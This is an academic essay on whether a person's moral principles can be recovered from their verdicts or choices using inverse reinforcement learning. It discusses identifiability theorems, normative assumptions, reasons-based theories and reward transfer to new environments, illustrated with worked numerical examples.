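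Suppose a woman judges that it would be wrong to break a promise to a friend who has since died, although nobody would be worse off. She may believe that promises bind whatever the consequences, in which case her verdict expresses her principle. Or she may believe that only harm matters, and misapply that principle because she cannot stop picturing her friend's disappointment. Asking her about other promises to the dead would not show which account is right, because both predict the same answers. A philosopher who thinks that only harm matters can explain away every contrary verdict as a mistake of this kind, and opponents can do the same with verdicts that contradict their own views.

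Unlike a robot watching someone clean a table, an observer of the woman can also hear which of her verdicts she stands by, and why. This difference is important, but the theorem covers speech as well as action. Any principle, paired with a suitable planner, would produce the same explanation. Her explanation is therefore evidence about her principle only if the observer assumes that she is usually right about her own reasons.

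### Alice and Bob

Even a perfectly rational person's choices may not reveal their values. Alice gives a probability of 70 per cent to the moral theory that only welfare matters and 30 per cent to the theory that promises matter in themselves. Bob is certain that welfare and promises both matter, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Breaking a certain promise scores 2 more than keeping it on the first theory and 5 less on the second. Alice calculates that the expected score for breaking it, relative to keeping it, is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, and Bob gets the same number as a weighted sum. Both therefore keep the promise, and they would make the same choice in every other case too.

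The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to help them. If an argument convinced Alice that only welfare matters, she would break the promise, but Bob would have no reason to change. One reply is that an observer should watch how each of them responds to new arguments. Alice would also look for such arguments, unlike Bob. If the observer can talk to Alice, the simplest test is to give her the argument and see what she does.

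This reply succeeds against the case as stated, because Alice and Bob have different policies once those policies cover situations in which they learn something. The ambiguity comes from observing them in too few situations. The case still shows that a record of verdicts can omit the situations that matter most. If nobody knows an argument that would settle Alice's question, nobody can observe how she would respond to one. But then acting on the weighted mixture is the best anyone can do for either of them. The problem is harder for a real person in Alice's position, who would not weigh her doubts so neatly.

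Interpreting Alice's response to an argument also requires an assumption. In a forum essay, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button. The switch may coerce a machine that wants to press the first button, free a machine that wants to press the second from a constraint, or change what the machine wants. All three interpretations fit a complete description of the machine's behaviour. Similarly, when an argument changes Alice's verdicts, an observer could say that she has learned something, that a clever speaker has misled her, or that her values have changed.

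### Normative assumptions

Values may still be knowable. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observation alone. These are assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and they separate planner–reward pairs that predict the same behaviour.

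Shah and colleagues measured how much such assumptions can contribute. They simulated twelve kinds of agent, including short-sighted, impatient and overconfident ones, moving around small grids in which seven squares had rewards. A neural network inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. A perfect planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and the table shows the average share of the maximum possible reward it earned.

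| Assumption about the agent | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| It plans in the same way in every task | 2.6% |
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
| It is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| It plans in the same way in every task and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| It plans in the same way in every task, and its rewards in 7,000 tasks are known | 89.5% |

The assumption that an agent always plans in the same way achieved almost nothing alone, since it does not distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its opposite. Training the network to imitate an optimal agent first, and then letting it adapt, raised the result from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent. The agents were simulated, with biases the researchers had programmed, so the figures are weak evidence about real people. But they show that a vague assumption of competence can be more useful than thousands of demonstrations. The last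 row suggests that moral inquiry could study how people err when their principle is not in doubt, and use the pattern to interpret their verdicts in disputed cases. This works only if people err in the same way in both kinds of case.

An observer who assumes less about a chooser can infer less about the chooser's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that the chooser is learning and will eventually do about as well as possible. In general, that observer can find out which action the chooser prefers in each state, but not how the other actions compare. Under the stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate the rewards themselves, with an error that depends on how often the chooser visits each state. Rawat and Rust explain that economists can do without an assumption of rationality if they only want to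 summarise behaviour, not infer preferences from it.

Regret is another possible source. If Ruth says "I shouldn't have done that", an observer could assume that she is usually right. The essay *Normative assumptions* warns that a machine relying on this alone might simply try to minimise regret, and suggests also asking people when their regrets are genuine. A sequel with the same main title points out that people lie and deceive themselves in those answers too.

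The sequel is instead about what people regard as irrelevant. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day affects what we want to eat. But offering more for a product after hearing a high random number seems irrational, because the number is unrelated to anything we care about. A lower offer would be easier to defend if the seller had insulted the buyer, and would seem quite reasonable if the insult had been broadcast to the world. Each of these factors changes the price offered, and whether we call the change a bias depends on our view of what people value. The essay concedes that such views are vague and different cultures would apply them differently.

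Moral philosophers already make assumptions about the chooser. Rawls's rule for discarding unreliable judgments specifies part of a planner: the conditions in which it goes wrong. Nobody could derive that rule from the judgments alone.

In the discussion below Armstrong's essay on the buttons, a commenter argues that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer values from choices. The commenter notes that picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich is already evidence against any theory that people always do what they least want. Armstrong replies that each such example excludes some absurd pairs but leaves countless others, so anyone who kept adding examples would end up specifying human values by hand. Neither has shown how many examples would be needed.

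Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful and a gloomy possibility. In the hopeful one, a machine needs only a few labelled examples of biases and preferences before it can make sense of psychology papers and novels, which were previously just more human behaviour to predict. A commenter adds that what people approve of often differs from what they do, and that comparing the two could expose some biases. The moral counterpart would be to compare a person's conduct with their moral judgments, though this would miss any bias that affects both.

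Values and biases may be too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong notes that the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. If someone condemns a harmless act because it disgusts them, observers will disagree about whether the judgment reflects a principle or an error.

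## The view that a moral principle is more than a reward function

Several philosophers and computer scientists would say that an observer who made all the right assumptions about a chooser and recovered the reward function exactly might still not have found the chooser's moral principle. A principle is supposed to explain verdicts as well as produce them, and a rule that gives one number to each action in each state may be unable to express some principles.

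### The same verdicts for different reasons

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles. In his versions, the Kantian follows the principles everyone could rationally will, the rule consequentialist follows those whose universal acceptance would make things go best, and the contractualist follows those nobody could reasonably reject.

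Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants all this for the sake of argument but replies that the theories still conflict because they give competing accounts of what makes an act wrong. A consequentialist would say a certain lie was wrong because of the results of accepting principles that allow such lies, while a Kantian would say it was wrong because not everyone could will such principles. Baumann adds that Parfit never specifies whether the theories agree in every possible world or only in ours, although later remarks suggest the former. If they agreed only in ours, philosophers could still tell them apart by inventing cases.

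Philosophers called consequentialisers hope to match the verdicts of any plausible moral theory by ranking outcomes. They count violations of a rival theory's requirements as bad outcomes, and rank outcomes so that the best available act is always the one the theory requires. For example, they represent a ban on lying by giving a very low value to outcomes in which one has lied. Inverse reinforcement learning arguably does the same with everyone whose behaviour it models, although this comparison is an inference. Someone may keep promises because she thinks they bind her, whatever the results, and the method will still represent her as collecting a reward for keeping them.

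Critics complain that such a ranking explains nothing because it was derived from the verdicts. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a chapter of Baumann's (2025) book on moral underdetermination, quotes one critic who calls it an "explanatory fifth wheel". The chapter argues that someone could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting their judgments about outcomes and about acts until the two fitted together. This is a good defence of a person who has actually done so, but it does not apply to a reward function that an algorithm has fitted to a record of choices.

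The chapter also compares two consequentialists. One values equality in itself. The other values only people's good, but thinks that extra good counts for less when it goes to someone who is already better off. The chapter suggests that they might reach the same conclusions, and with suitable weights they always do, at least for two people. Suppose the two people have welfare levels of 10 and 4. The egalitarian subtracts half the gap from the total, which gives 14 − 3 = 11. The other consequentialist counts each person's welfare fully up to the worse-off person's level and at half value above it, which gives 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The two formulas give the same result for every pair of welfare levels.

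Unlike Ruth and Owen, these two consequentialists have the same reward function, so no experiment on their choices between such distributions could distinguish them, however many environments it covered. The identifiability theorems do not address this ambiguity, because they are only about finding the reward function.

### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory in a way that keeps its reasons separate from its verdicts. One part of the representation, N, specifies which properties of the options matter in each context. The other part, a weighing relation written ⊵, specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative:

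R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K}.

Here K is the context, N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in that context, and R is the rightness function. For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts outweigh smaller ones. For Sen's dinner guest, the relevant property is politeness, which a slice of cake has only in relation to the other slices on the plate.

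Two theories can differ in what matters and still produce the same verdicts. Under ethical egoism, for example, everyone should pursue their own interests. On one version, what matters varies from person to person, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Ben's matters when Ben is. On another, the same thing matters for everyone, namely "the agent's own welfare". Dietrich and List prove that if their framework can represent a theory on which different properties matter in different contexts, there is also a theory with the same verdicts on which the same properties matter everywhere. The second theory may have to use relational properties such as "own". Case judgments alone therefore cannot settle whether what matters varies from one culture to another.

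Other differences do affect verdicts. Dietrich and List discuss an agent who prefers saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment to curing one young person of a terminal illness, and prefers saving several billion people from a very slight impairment to saving the 10,000. But the agent would cure the young person rather than help the billions. These preferences form a cycle, so assigning a single number to each option cannot reproduce them. Dietrich and List explain the cycle by adding a property, disrespect, which an option has if someone loses far more by it than anyone would lose by an available alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the alternative is to cure the young person.

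A reward function can also reproduce the circle, because it can give the same action different numbers in different states, and a state can include the list of available options. But the function would contain only the numbers, and a reader would have to work out that they concern disrespect.

Recovering reasons also requires an assumption, made beforehand, about which properties are serious candidates for being relevant. Dietrich and List show that if any property may count as relevant, their method can represent every possible set of verdicts, using properties such as "being option x in context K". Such a representation is no more informative than a reward function that rewards whatever the person did.

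Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, illustrates the problem with a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the colour of the cup predicts the preference just as well, although it is not the person's reason. Swapping the cups would show whether taste or colour matters to the person, but no such test can separate two properties that necessarily go together, such as the two consequentialists' formulas.

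### Valuing one thing because of another

When someone values one thing as a means to another, the reason is easier to find. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. A utility function can record how much she values the vaccination and how much she values being free of flu, but not that she values one for the sake of the other. The paper therefore divides the value of an outcome o into two parts:

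V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

The value of o in itself is r(o). Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of a further outcome x, given the person's beliefs. Suppose the flu has a value of −10 for Miriam and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk of catching it from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccination is worth nothing in itself, but its impact is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If she stopped believing that the vaccine worked, the vaccination's value would fall to zero.

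An observer who knows this structure can infer values that nobody has acted on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health, which almost everyone values. The same reasoning covers catastrophes that have never happened, for which statistical methods have no precedents. The paper discusses values in general, but moral reasons should work similarly. If we know that someone objects to reading other people's letters because it invades privacy, we can guess what they would think of a machine that reads minds, which would be hard to do if we knew only that they objected.

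De Font-Reaulx also accuses inverse reinforcement learning of confusing reward with value. A machine that sees Miriam choose the vaccine may conclude that vaccination is rewarding in itself. This is a fair criticism of anyone who picks the simplest reward function that fits, but the theory does distinguish an action's immediate reward from its value. Potential shaping describes how an observer can confuse the two, by moving value from Miriam's later health to the vaccination. The environment includes her chance of catching the flu with and without the vaccine, so the reward function and the environment together can represent that she wants the vaccine for the sake of her health. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning provides the basic tools for this. An observer could test whether this is why she wants the vaccine by offering her one that she knows to be useless.

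There is no such test for the disagreement between Parfit's theorists. On the Kantian's view, keeping a promise is an instance of following a principle that everyone could will, not a means of following one. An experimenter therefore cannot remove the connection between keeping promises and following such principles to see whether the Kantian still keeps promises.

### Norms that depend on the past

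Some critics doubt that reward functions can even produce the right verdicts. Suppose Ruth and a friend have lunch every week and take turns paying. Whether Ruth ought to pay depends on who paid last time. If the state records only that the bill has arrived, no policy based on the state can reliably get this right. If Ruth always pays, she also paid last time, so she is wrong every week after the first. If she never pays, her friend paid last time, so she is wrong again. The best she can do is toss a coin, which makes her right half the time.

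Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give an abstract example with the same structure. It has three states and two norms, which together require the agent to alternate between two actions in one of the states. For any reward function on these states, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, and no such policy obeys the norms. The paper says such a policy would break them half the time, but it would break them almost every time, as Ruth would if she always paid. Only a policy that chose at random could reduce that to half. Under a constant reward, alternating would also be optimal, but the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

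The natural reply is to include the history in the state. If the state records who paid last, a reward of 1 for taking one's turn produces the right verdicts. The definition of a Markov decision process requires this anyway, and the promise environment already does it, since its state records whether a promise is standing or broken, which is a fact about the past. The example therefore shows that an observer can choose the wrong states, but it doesn't show that the norm has no reward function.

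Arnold and colleagues anticipate this reply. They use "moral splitting" to mean dividing a state in two because of a morally relevant difference in its history, and they point out that inverse reinforcement learning does not determine which states to split. To allow for every conceivable norm, each state would have to contain the agent's entire history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not reuse anything it learned. One could merge states that are morally alike, which they call "moral grouping", but the judgment about which states are alike also has to come from outside the method.

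The theorems imply another problem, which Arnold and colleagues do not discuss. For a Boltzmann-rational chooser, observed choices leave one free number for each state, so splitting a state makes the reward function more ambiguous. If the last ten weeks of lunches all mattered, the single state "the bill has arrived" would become 1,024 states, each with its own free number. If the entire history mattered, an observer could not even estimate the policy by counting. Dietrich and List have a similar result for moral theories. If each option's description includes its whole context, a ranking of the options can reproduce any set of verdicts, but only by restating each one.

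Writing history into the state works well when a norm depends on a few known facts, as turn-taking and promising do. For other norms, Arnold and colleagues suggest learning a finite automaton instead of a reward function. A finite automaton is a simple machine that tracks a few facts and updates them after each event. A learner could infer it from examples of acceptable and unacceptable histories, so the data would help determine which facts to track, though Arnold and colleagues describe this as a challenging problem. People can also state the norm directly, and existing software can translate simple instructions into logical form.

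### Priorities about a whole rule

Whether a decision is fair may also depend on decisions in other cases, including future ones. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to learn what people want from an automated decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys. In their model, a rule F selects an output for every possible case. A person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible or not letting harm fall disproportionately on one group. Each priority has a weight and a utility u(F), which ranks whole rules.

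Researchers rarely ask people to compare whole rules. They usually describe one case, x, and ask whether the rule should select y or y′. To answer, a person may have to consider what the rule does in all the other cases, which Flanigan and Si call the background. For each background rule F, the priority favours y by

Δ(F) = u(F changed to select y in case x) − u(F changed to select y′ in case x).

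If a priority, such as saving the larger number, is "perfectly separable", this difference is the same whatever the background. The standard models of such comparisons, including the Boltzmann model of a choice between two options, give each output in each case a score and add noise. Flanigan and Si prove that these models are correct only if all of a person's priorities are perfectly separable and the person is never torn or indifferent.

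Equality is different because the value of giving someone one good depends on who gets the other. Suppose a rule must give each of two equally useful goods to either Mara or Jon, and an egalitarian priority scores a rule 1 if each person gets one good and 0 otherwise. Giving the first good to Mara rather than Jon raises the score by 1 if Jon gets the second, and lowers it by 1 if Mara does. Of the four possible rules, taken as backgrounds for this choice, two favour Mara and two favour Jon, equally strongly. Flanigan and Si call such a priority "perfectly inseparable".

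They assume that people combine the evidence from different backgrounds symmetrically, for instance by averaging it, so the evidence for Mara and for Jon cancels out. They prove more generally that removing all perfectly inseparable priorities from a person's values changes that person's answers no more than changing the amount of noise. If the amount of noise is unknown, even unlimited case-by-case comparisons cannot reveal how much weight such a priority has, which could be none or almost all of it.

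Suppose Mara is the judge's sister, and the judge gives equality a weight of 90 per cent and family 10 per cent. The family priority scores a rule by Mara's share of the goods, so it favours her by 0.5 in each comparison, or 0.05 after weighting. At β = 20, the judge chooses Mara 73 per cent of the time. A judge who cared only about family and had β = 2 would choose her just as often. An observer who used the standard model would conclude that the judge cares only about family and would recommend giving Mara both goods. That rule scores 0.1 by the first judge's weights, while giving each person one good scores 0.95 and the worst possible rule scores 0.

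Less extreme priorities do affect the answers, but an observer can misread them. In another of Flanigan and Si's examples, the judge wants to give, say, 60 per cent of the goods to Mara and 40 per cent to Jon, and penalises a rule by its squared distance from these shares. Giving each person one good scores −0.02, giving both to Mara scores −0.32, and giving both to Jon scores −0.72. For either good, choosing Mara is better by 0.70 if the other good goes to Jon, and choosing Jon is better by 0.30 if it goes to Mara. On average, choosing Mara is better by 0.20, so the judge favours her for each good. An observer who combined these verdicts would again recommend giving Mara both goods, although the judge wants them to have one each.

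Here too, one can describe the cases more fully. Asked "Jon has already received one good; who should get the other?", the egalitarian will choose Mara. Such questions would reveal the priority, and Flanigan and Si's result does not rule them out, because it concerns comparisons that do not specify the background. But if a rule will decide thousands of cases, someone has to summarise the background, and they will mention each person's share only if they already suspect that shares matter.

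The result also depends on assuming symmetry. A judge who imagined a typical background, in which people like Jon usually lose out, would lean towards Jon. The judge's answers would then give some evidence of a concern for equality, though an observer might mistake it for favouritism.

A single score also doesn't distinguish not caring from feeling torn. In Flanigan and Si's examples, a person might not care whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but feel torn between their mother and a thousand strangers. If people must choose, their choices may look random in both cases. In simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision.

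### Asking for reasons

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. This should help, though they have not yet developed it into a tested method. The judge with the sister could say that she wants an equal division. The two consequentialists who use the same reward function would give different answers when asked whether equality matters in itself.

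People's answers about their own reasons would still need interpretation. Someone who wants a rule to save as many people as possible might score it by how often it saves the larger group, or might reject any rule that ever fails to. Flanigan and Si point out that the person may not know which they mean. It seems safe to assume that people are usually right about their own reasons when Ruth says she is paying because it is her turn. The assumption is less safe for the deep explanations that interest philosophers, because many people have never considered whether an act is right because of its results or because everyone could will its principle.

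Perhaps such people have no deeper principle for an observer to recover. Baumann makes a related point about moral truth. It is much harder to believe that a word has a meaning its speakers could never discover than that the number of stars is either even or odd, even if we can never find out which. Baumann thinks that truths about what makes acts right are more like meanings. This seems even more plausible for one person's principles. If nothing she would ever say or do favours one explanation over another, it is hard to see why either should count as hers.

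Stated reasons also don't settle which moral theory is correct, since Kantians and consequentialists can both state theirs sincerely. Baumann considers whether other merits, such as simplicity, could decide between theories that give the same verdicts, but doubts that we could weigh these merits against each other. New data often separate scientific theories that once fitted the evidence equally well, but moral theories usually cover all possible cases, so no future case will separate two that really are equivalent. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what is right, but an observer who only wants to know what a person believes can accept that person's reasons without deciding whether they are good.

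### Differences that never alter a verdict

People can reach the same moral verdicts for different reasons. The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks that not much is at stake in this difference, and anyone who wants only verdicts can tolerate the ambiguity. Dietrich and List compare Dreier's view to the view that a scientific theory only has to fit the observations, and reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree. Baumann objects that moral theories also aim to explain, which is true, but it doesn't follow that the explanation affects what anyone should do.

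Some differences that look purely explanatory change verdicts in other cases. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* discusses a president who must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think the president ought to do it but would still be acting wrongly. Consequentialists who also think the president ought to do it conclude that it is simply right. The two groups agree on what the president ought to do, but they may disagree about what the president owes afterward, because someone who has acted wrongly may owe an apology or compensation. Since such disagreements are possible, the chapter does not present this as a complete case of underdetermination.

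Reasons can also guide people when a new kind of case arises. The two consequentialists agreed about every distribution between two people. Suppose they must now choose between giving three people welfare levels of 10, 9 and 4 and giving each of them 6. If the egalitarian still subtracts half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, the unequal distribution is worth 23 − 3 = 20 and the equal one 18. If the other consequentialist still halves any welfare above the level of the worst-off person, the unequal distribution is worth 12 + 5.5 = 17.5 and the equal one 18. An observer could not have predicted this disagreement from their shared reward function for two people alone, but might have predicted it from their reasons.

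If two explanations agree in every possible case, including on questions of blame and apology, Dreier seems to be right that the choice between them makes no difference to action. The choice would still matter to someone who wanted to understand morality. In practice, nobody has checked every case, so we rarely know whether a difference in reasons would affect action.

### What remains of the comparison

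Each row of the original table of correspondences needs a qualification. These qualifications are inferences from the arguments above, since none of these authors tests the whole comparison.

| Correspondence | How far it holds |
|---|---|
| Reward function and moral principle | A reward function can reproduce a principle's verdicts, but it does not state the reasons |
| Policy and pattern of verdicts | This holds if the principle judges each case separately, but separate verdicts may not add up to the rule a person wants |
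| Environment and range of cases | This holds if each case includes the relevant history and background |
| Behavioural model and reliability of the judge | This holds, but the model must also cover what the judge assumes when a case is incomplete |
| Transformations that leave choices unchanged and rival principles | This holds only for principles that differ in their reward functions |

The theorems understate how underdetermined moral principles are for an observer who has only verdicts. Under the theorems, the two consequentialists count as having one principle because they share a reward function. The theorems also take the states as given, although someone has to decide which facts about the past and other cases the states include.

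An observer who can ask questions faces less underdetermination than the theorems imply. Many of the reward functions that fit a person's choices are not principles that anyone would defend. For example, one reward function that fitted Ruth's apologies rewarded her when her friend rejected them. Ruth could rule it out by saying she hopes her friend will forgive her, provided the observer believes her.

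## Whether a fitted reward gives the right verdicts in new situations

The reward function that rewards Ruth for rejected apologies predicts her behaviour perfectly as long as her friend accepts half of her apologies. If the friend became more forgiving, an observer using that function would wrongly expect Ruth to apologise less often. The four views disagree about how serious this problem is, and about whether reward functions that agree on the observed cases will also agree in the cases where someone wants to use them.

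### A change in the odds

Suppose a lifeguard can attempt a rescue or do nothing. Doing nothing has a reward of 0, half of all attempts succeed, and nothing else depends on the choice. The table shows three reward functions and the expected reward of an attempt at different chances of success.

| Reward for success | Reward for failure | 50% chance | 90% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
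| 10 | −6 | 2 | 8.4 | −4.4 |
| −6 | 10 | 2 | −4.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At even odds, all three functions give a rescue attempt an expected reward of 2, so a Boltzmann-rational lifeguard with β = 1 attempts 88 per cent of rescues under any of them. The functions differ only by outcome redistribution, and no record of choices at even odds can distinguish them. At a 90 per cent chance of success, attempting the rescue has the higher expected reward under the first function, but doing nothing has the higher expected reward under the second.

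*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that this can happen to any action whose odds change. Let T₁ be the transition probabilities where the observer learned the reward and T₂ those where she will use it. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then some reward function R₂ fits the original data as well as the true one does and also satisfies

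Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a)

for every state and action where T₁ and T₂ differ. The original data therefore place no limit on the expected reward of those actions in the new environment.

The proof needs only two equations for each action. If x is the reward for a successful rescue and y the reward for a failed one, fitting the old data requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 2. To give the rescue an expected reward of 100 at the new odds, we also need 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. The solution is x = 124.5 and y = −120.5. Two different sets of odds always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

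The result applies to anything an observer could compute from action values, including the policies of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised choosers. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of single steps, except for outcomes that could not occur before. For example, if rescues can now also injure bystanders, the old data do not constrain the reward for that outcome. *GIFT* (2026), which studies how robots can adapt what they learn from people, describes a similar failure in practice, where a learned reward function may give arbitrary or misleading values to states that contain something new.

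### Limits on the damage

The theorem allows rewards of any size, and small changes in the chance of success reverse a verdict only if the rewards are extreme. At a 51 per cent chance of success, a function that fits the old data gives the rescue an expected reward of −4.4 only if success is worth −318 and failure 322. If we assume that every reward is between −10 and 10, every function that fits the old data recommends the rescue when the chance of success is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

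We could also assume that a successful rescue is at least as good as a failed one. This excludes the second function in the table, and under all the remaining ones the rescue is worth attempting whenever the odds improve. Their verdicts can still differ when the odds get worse. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the rescue is worth attempting if the reward for success is below 4.5, but not if it is above.

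The stronger assumption that rewards depend only on the state and the action removes outcome redistribution. Only potential shaping remains, but it is enough to make Ruth and Owen disagree when their friends become forgiving. The assumption also rules out a lifeguard who cares whether the swimmer lives. An observer can represent this concern by treating "saved" and "lost" as separate states with their own rewards, but the ambiguity then returns as potential shaping.

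None of these papers discusses moral principles, but the same problem can arise for them without perverse rewards. One lifeguard may care about the result (a reward of 10 for success and −6 for failure), while another may care about trying (a reward of 2 either way). On a calm beach they behave identically. In a storm, when one rescue in ten succeeds, the first should stay ashore and the second should swim out. Their agreement in familiar cases therefore doesn't justify applying either principle where the same act has different consequences.

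### When learned rewards transfer

Several papers give conditions under which a learned reward function also works in new environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider experts, the agents whose choices are observed, who share a reward function but act in different environments. They call a learned reward function ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, the best policy under that function earns at most ε less than the best possible policy, measured by the experts' true rewards.

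With two experts, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)).

Here ε̂ is how far the worse of the two experts falls short of the best policy under the learned reward function. The angle θ measures how different the two environments are, and η and σ depend on the form of the choosers' noise and the range of possible rewards. When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

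With one expert, the loss in a new environment is at most

ε = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(φ)},

where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate reward functions and φ is the largest angle between the old environment and the new one. Even a perfect fit leaves the term with D, but it is small if the environments are similar. The rescue behaved in the same way when we limited the size of the rewards.

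These guarantees assume that every action and every state keeps some minimum probability, and that rewards depend only on the state and action. The bounds can be very loose. For an entropy-regularised chooser, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ the weight of the bonus for varied behaviour. If R = τ and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million, so the observer would need an almost perfect fit for the bound to be useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst case. They also simulated agents on a grid where wind sometimes pushed one expert north and the other east. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the learned rewards then worked better in new conditions, either with a south wind or with no wind and rearranged controls.

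Villin and colleagues divide the loss in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the observed ones, so more demonstrations in those environments will not reduce it. They tested several methods on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table shows its largest loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

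| Method | Ten training environments, all about equally different | Ten training environments, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infer a reward, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

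A reward inferred from a single environment did worse here than copying the expert's behaviour, even though the usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better than behaviour does. The inferred reward did better only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments. When the training environments all revealed the same information about the reward, all the methods performed similarly on them.

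### Transfer after choosing a convention

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to plan in a new environment using demonstrations from another. The observer has records of what happened after various actions in the new environment, but no demonstrations or rewards from it. The obvious method is to estimate the reward function first and then plan with it, but this carries errors in fitting the reward into the planning step. Hao and colleagues solve both steps together, so that small fitting errors largely cancel, though errors in estimating the transition probabilities remain.

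They prove an upper bound on the loss from the resulting policy. The bound shrinks as both sets of data grow, but halving it takes about sixteen times as much data. The proof assumes that the expert is entropy-regularised, that both environments share a reward function of states and actions, and that the data cover the situations the new policy will lead to.

A simulation of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions used 2,500 episodes of expert treatment and 25,000 from the changed environment. Solving the steps together reduced the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policy improved much less, with its loss falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

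With this method, the observer selects one of the fitting reward functions by convention, in this case by fixing the reward for giving no treatment. The guarantee applies to the function she selected, which may not be the true one. Such a convention is harmless in the original environment, but it becomes a substantive assumption in a new one. Suppose an observer fits a reward function to Ruth and Owen's original choices and uses it to predict what they will do once friends overlook every breach. She will expect them to keep 73 per cent of their promises if she sets the rewards for both wrongs to 0, and 82 per cent if she sets the rewards for both right acts to 0, but Owen keeps 27 per cent.

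An observer who has no such convention and no new data may still have to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, recommend averaging over the reward functions that fit, instead of picking one arbitrarily or guarding against the worst. They show that this is equivalent to planning with the average of those functions. They also warn that giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits makes some policies more likely than others before any observation, and they propose weights that avoid this.

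Averaging rewards that depend on outcomes causes a similar problem. With limits of −10 and 10 and equal weights, the average of all the reward functions that fit the lifeguard's choices assigns 2 to both success and failure. An observer who used this average would recommend a rescue that was certain to fail. The average matches the principle that only trying matters, even though averaging was supposed to express ignorance about what the lifeguard values.

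### What the four views can say

People who regard the ambiguity as harmless can accept all this, since they claimed only that it is harmless in the same environment. They can extend the claim to slightly different environments if they limit the size of the rewards. Much of ordinary moral life may involve only slight differences. For example, a nurse who has learned a ward's standards from its past decisions will mostly meet patients with similar prospects. The claim is much weaker when a new treatment changes those prospects, or in thought experiments designed to be unlike anything familiar.

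The results support those who recommend more varied situations, because the theorem about changed odds assumes that the data come from one environment. If an observer also watches the lifeguard at a 90 per cent chance of success, the observer has two equations for the two unknown rewards and can solve them. But an act with ten possible outcomes requires ten sufficiently different sets of odds. The theorems that guarantee identification from two environments don't have this requirement because they assume that rewards do not depend on outcomes.

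Sceptics can point out that the favourable results depended heavily on assumptions. The observer assumed, rather than learned from the lifeguard's choices, that rewards lie between −10 and 10, that success is no worse than failure, and that rewards belong to acts. Some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others. Hardly anyone would doubt that a lifeguard prefers successful rescues, but the assumption that rewards belong to acts concerns what the observer wants to find out: whether the lifeguard cares about results or only about trying.

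Someone who thinks a principle is more than a reward function would naturally ask the lifeguards why they swim out. "Because she might live" and "because you have to try" lead to different predictions about what they will do in the storm. *GIFT* similarly recommends basing a robot's learned reward on a person's broader intention instead of on correlations in the training examples. The lifeguard example shows that a sentence of explanation can replace many observations, if the observer trusts it. It does not show that a reward function leaves anything out, because the lifeguards' reasons help by revealing a difference in rewards.

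### Testing a particular set of cases

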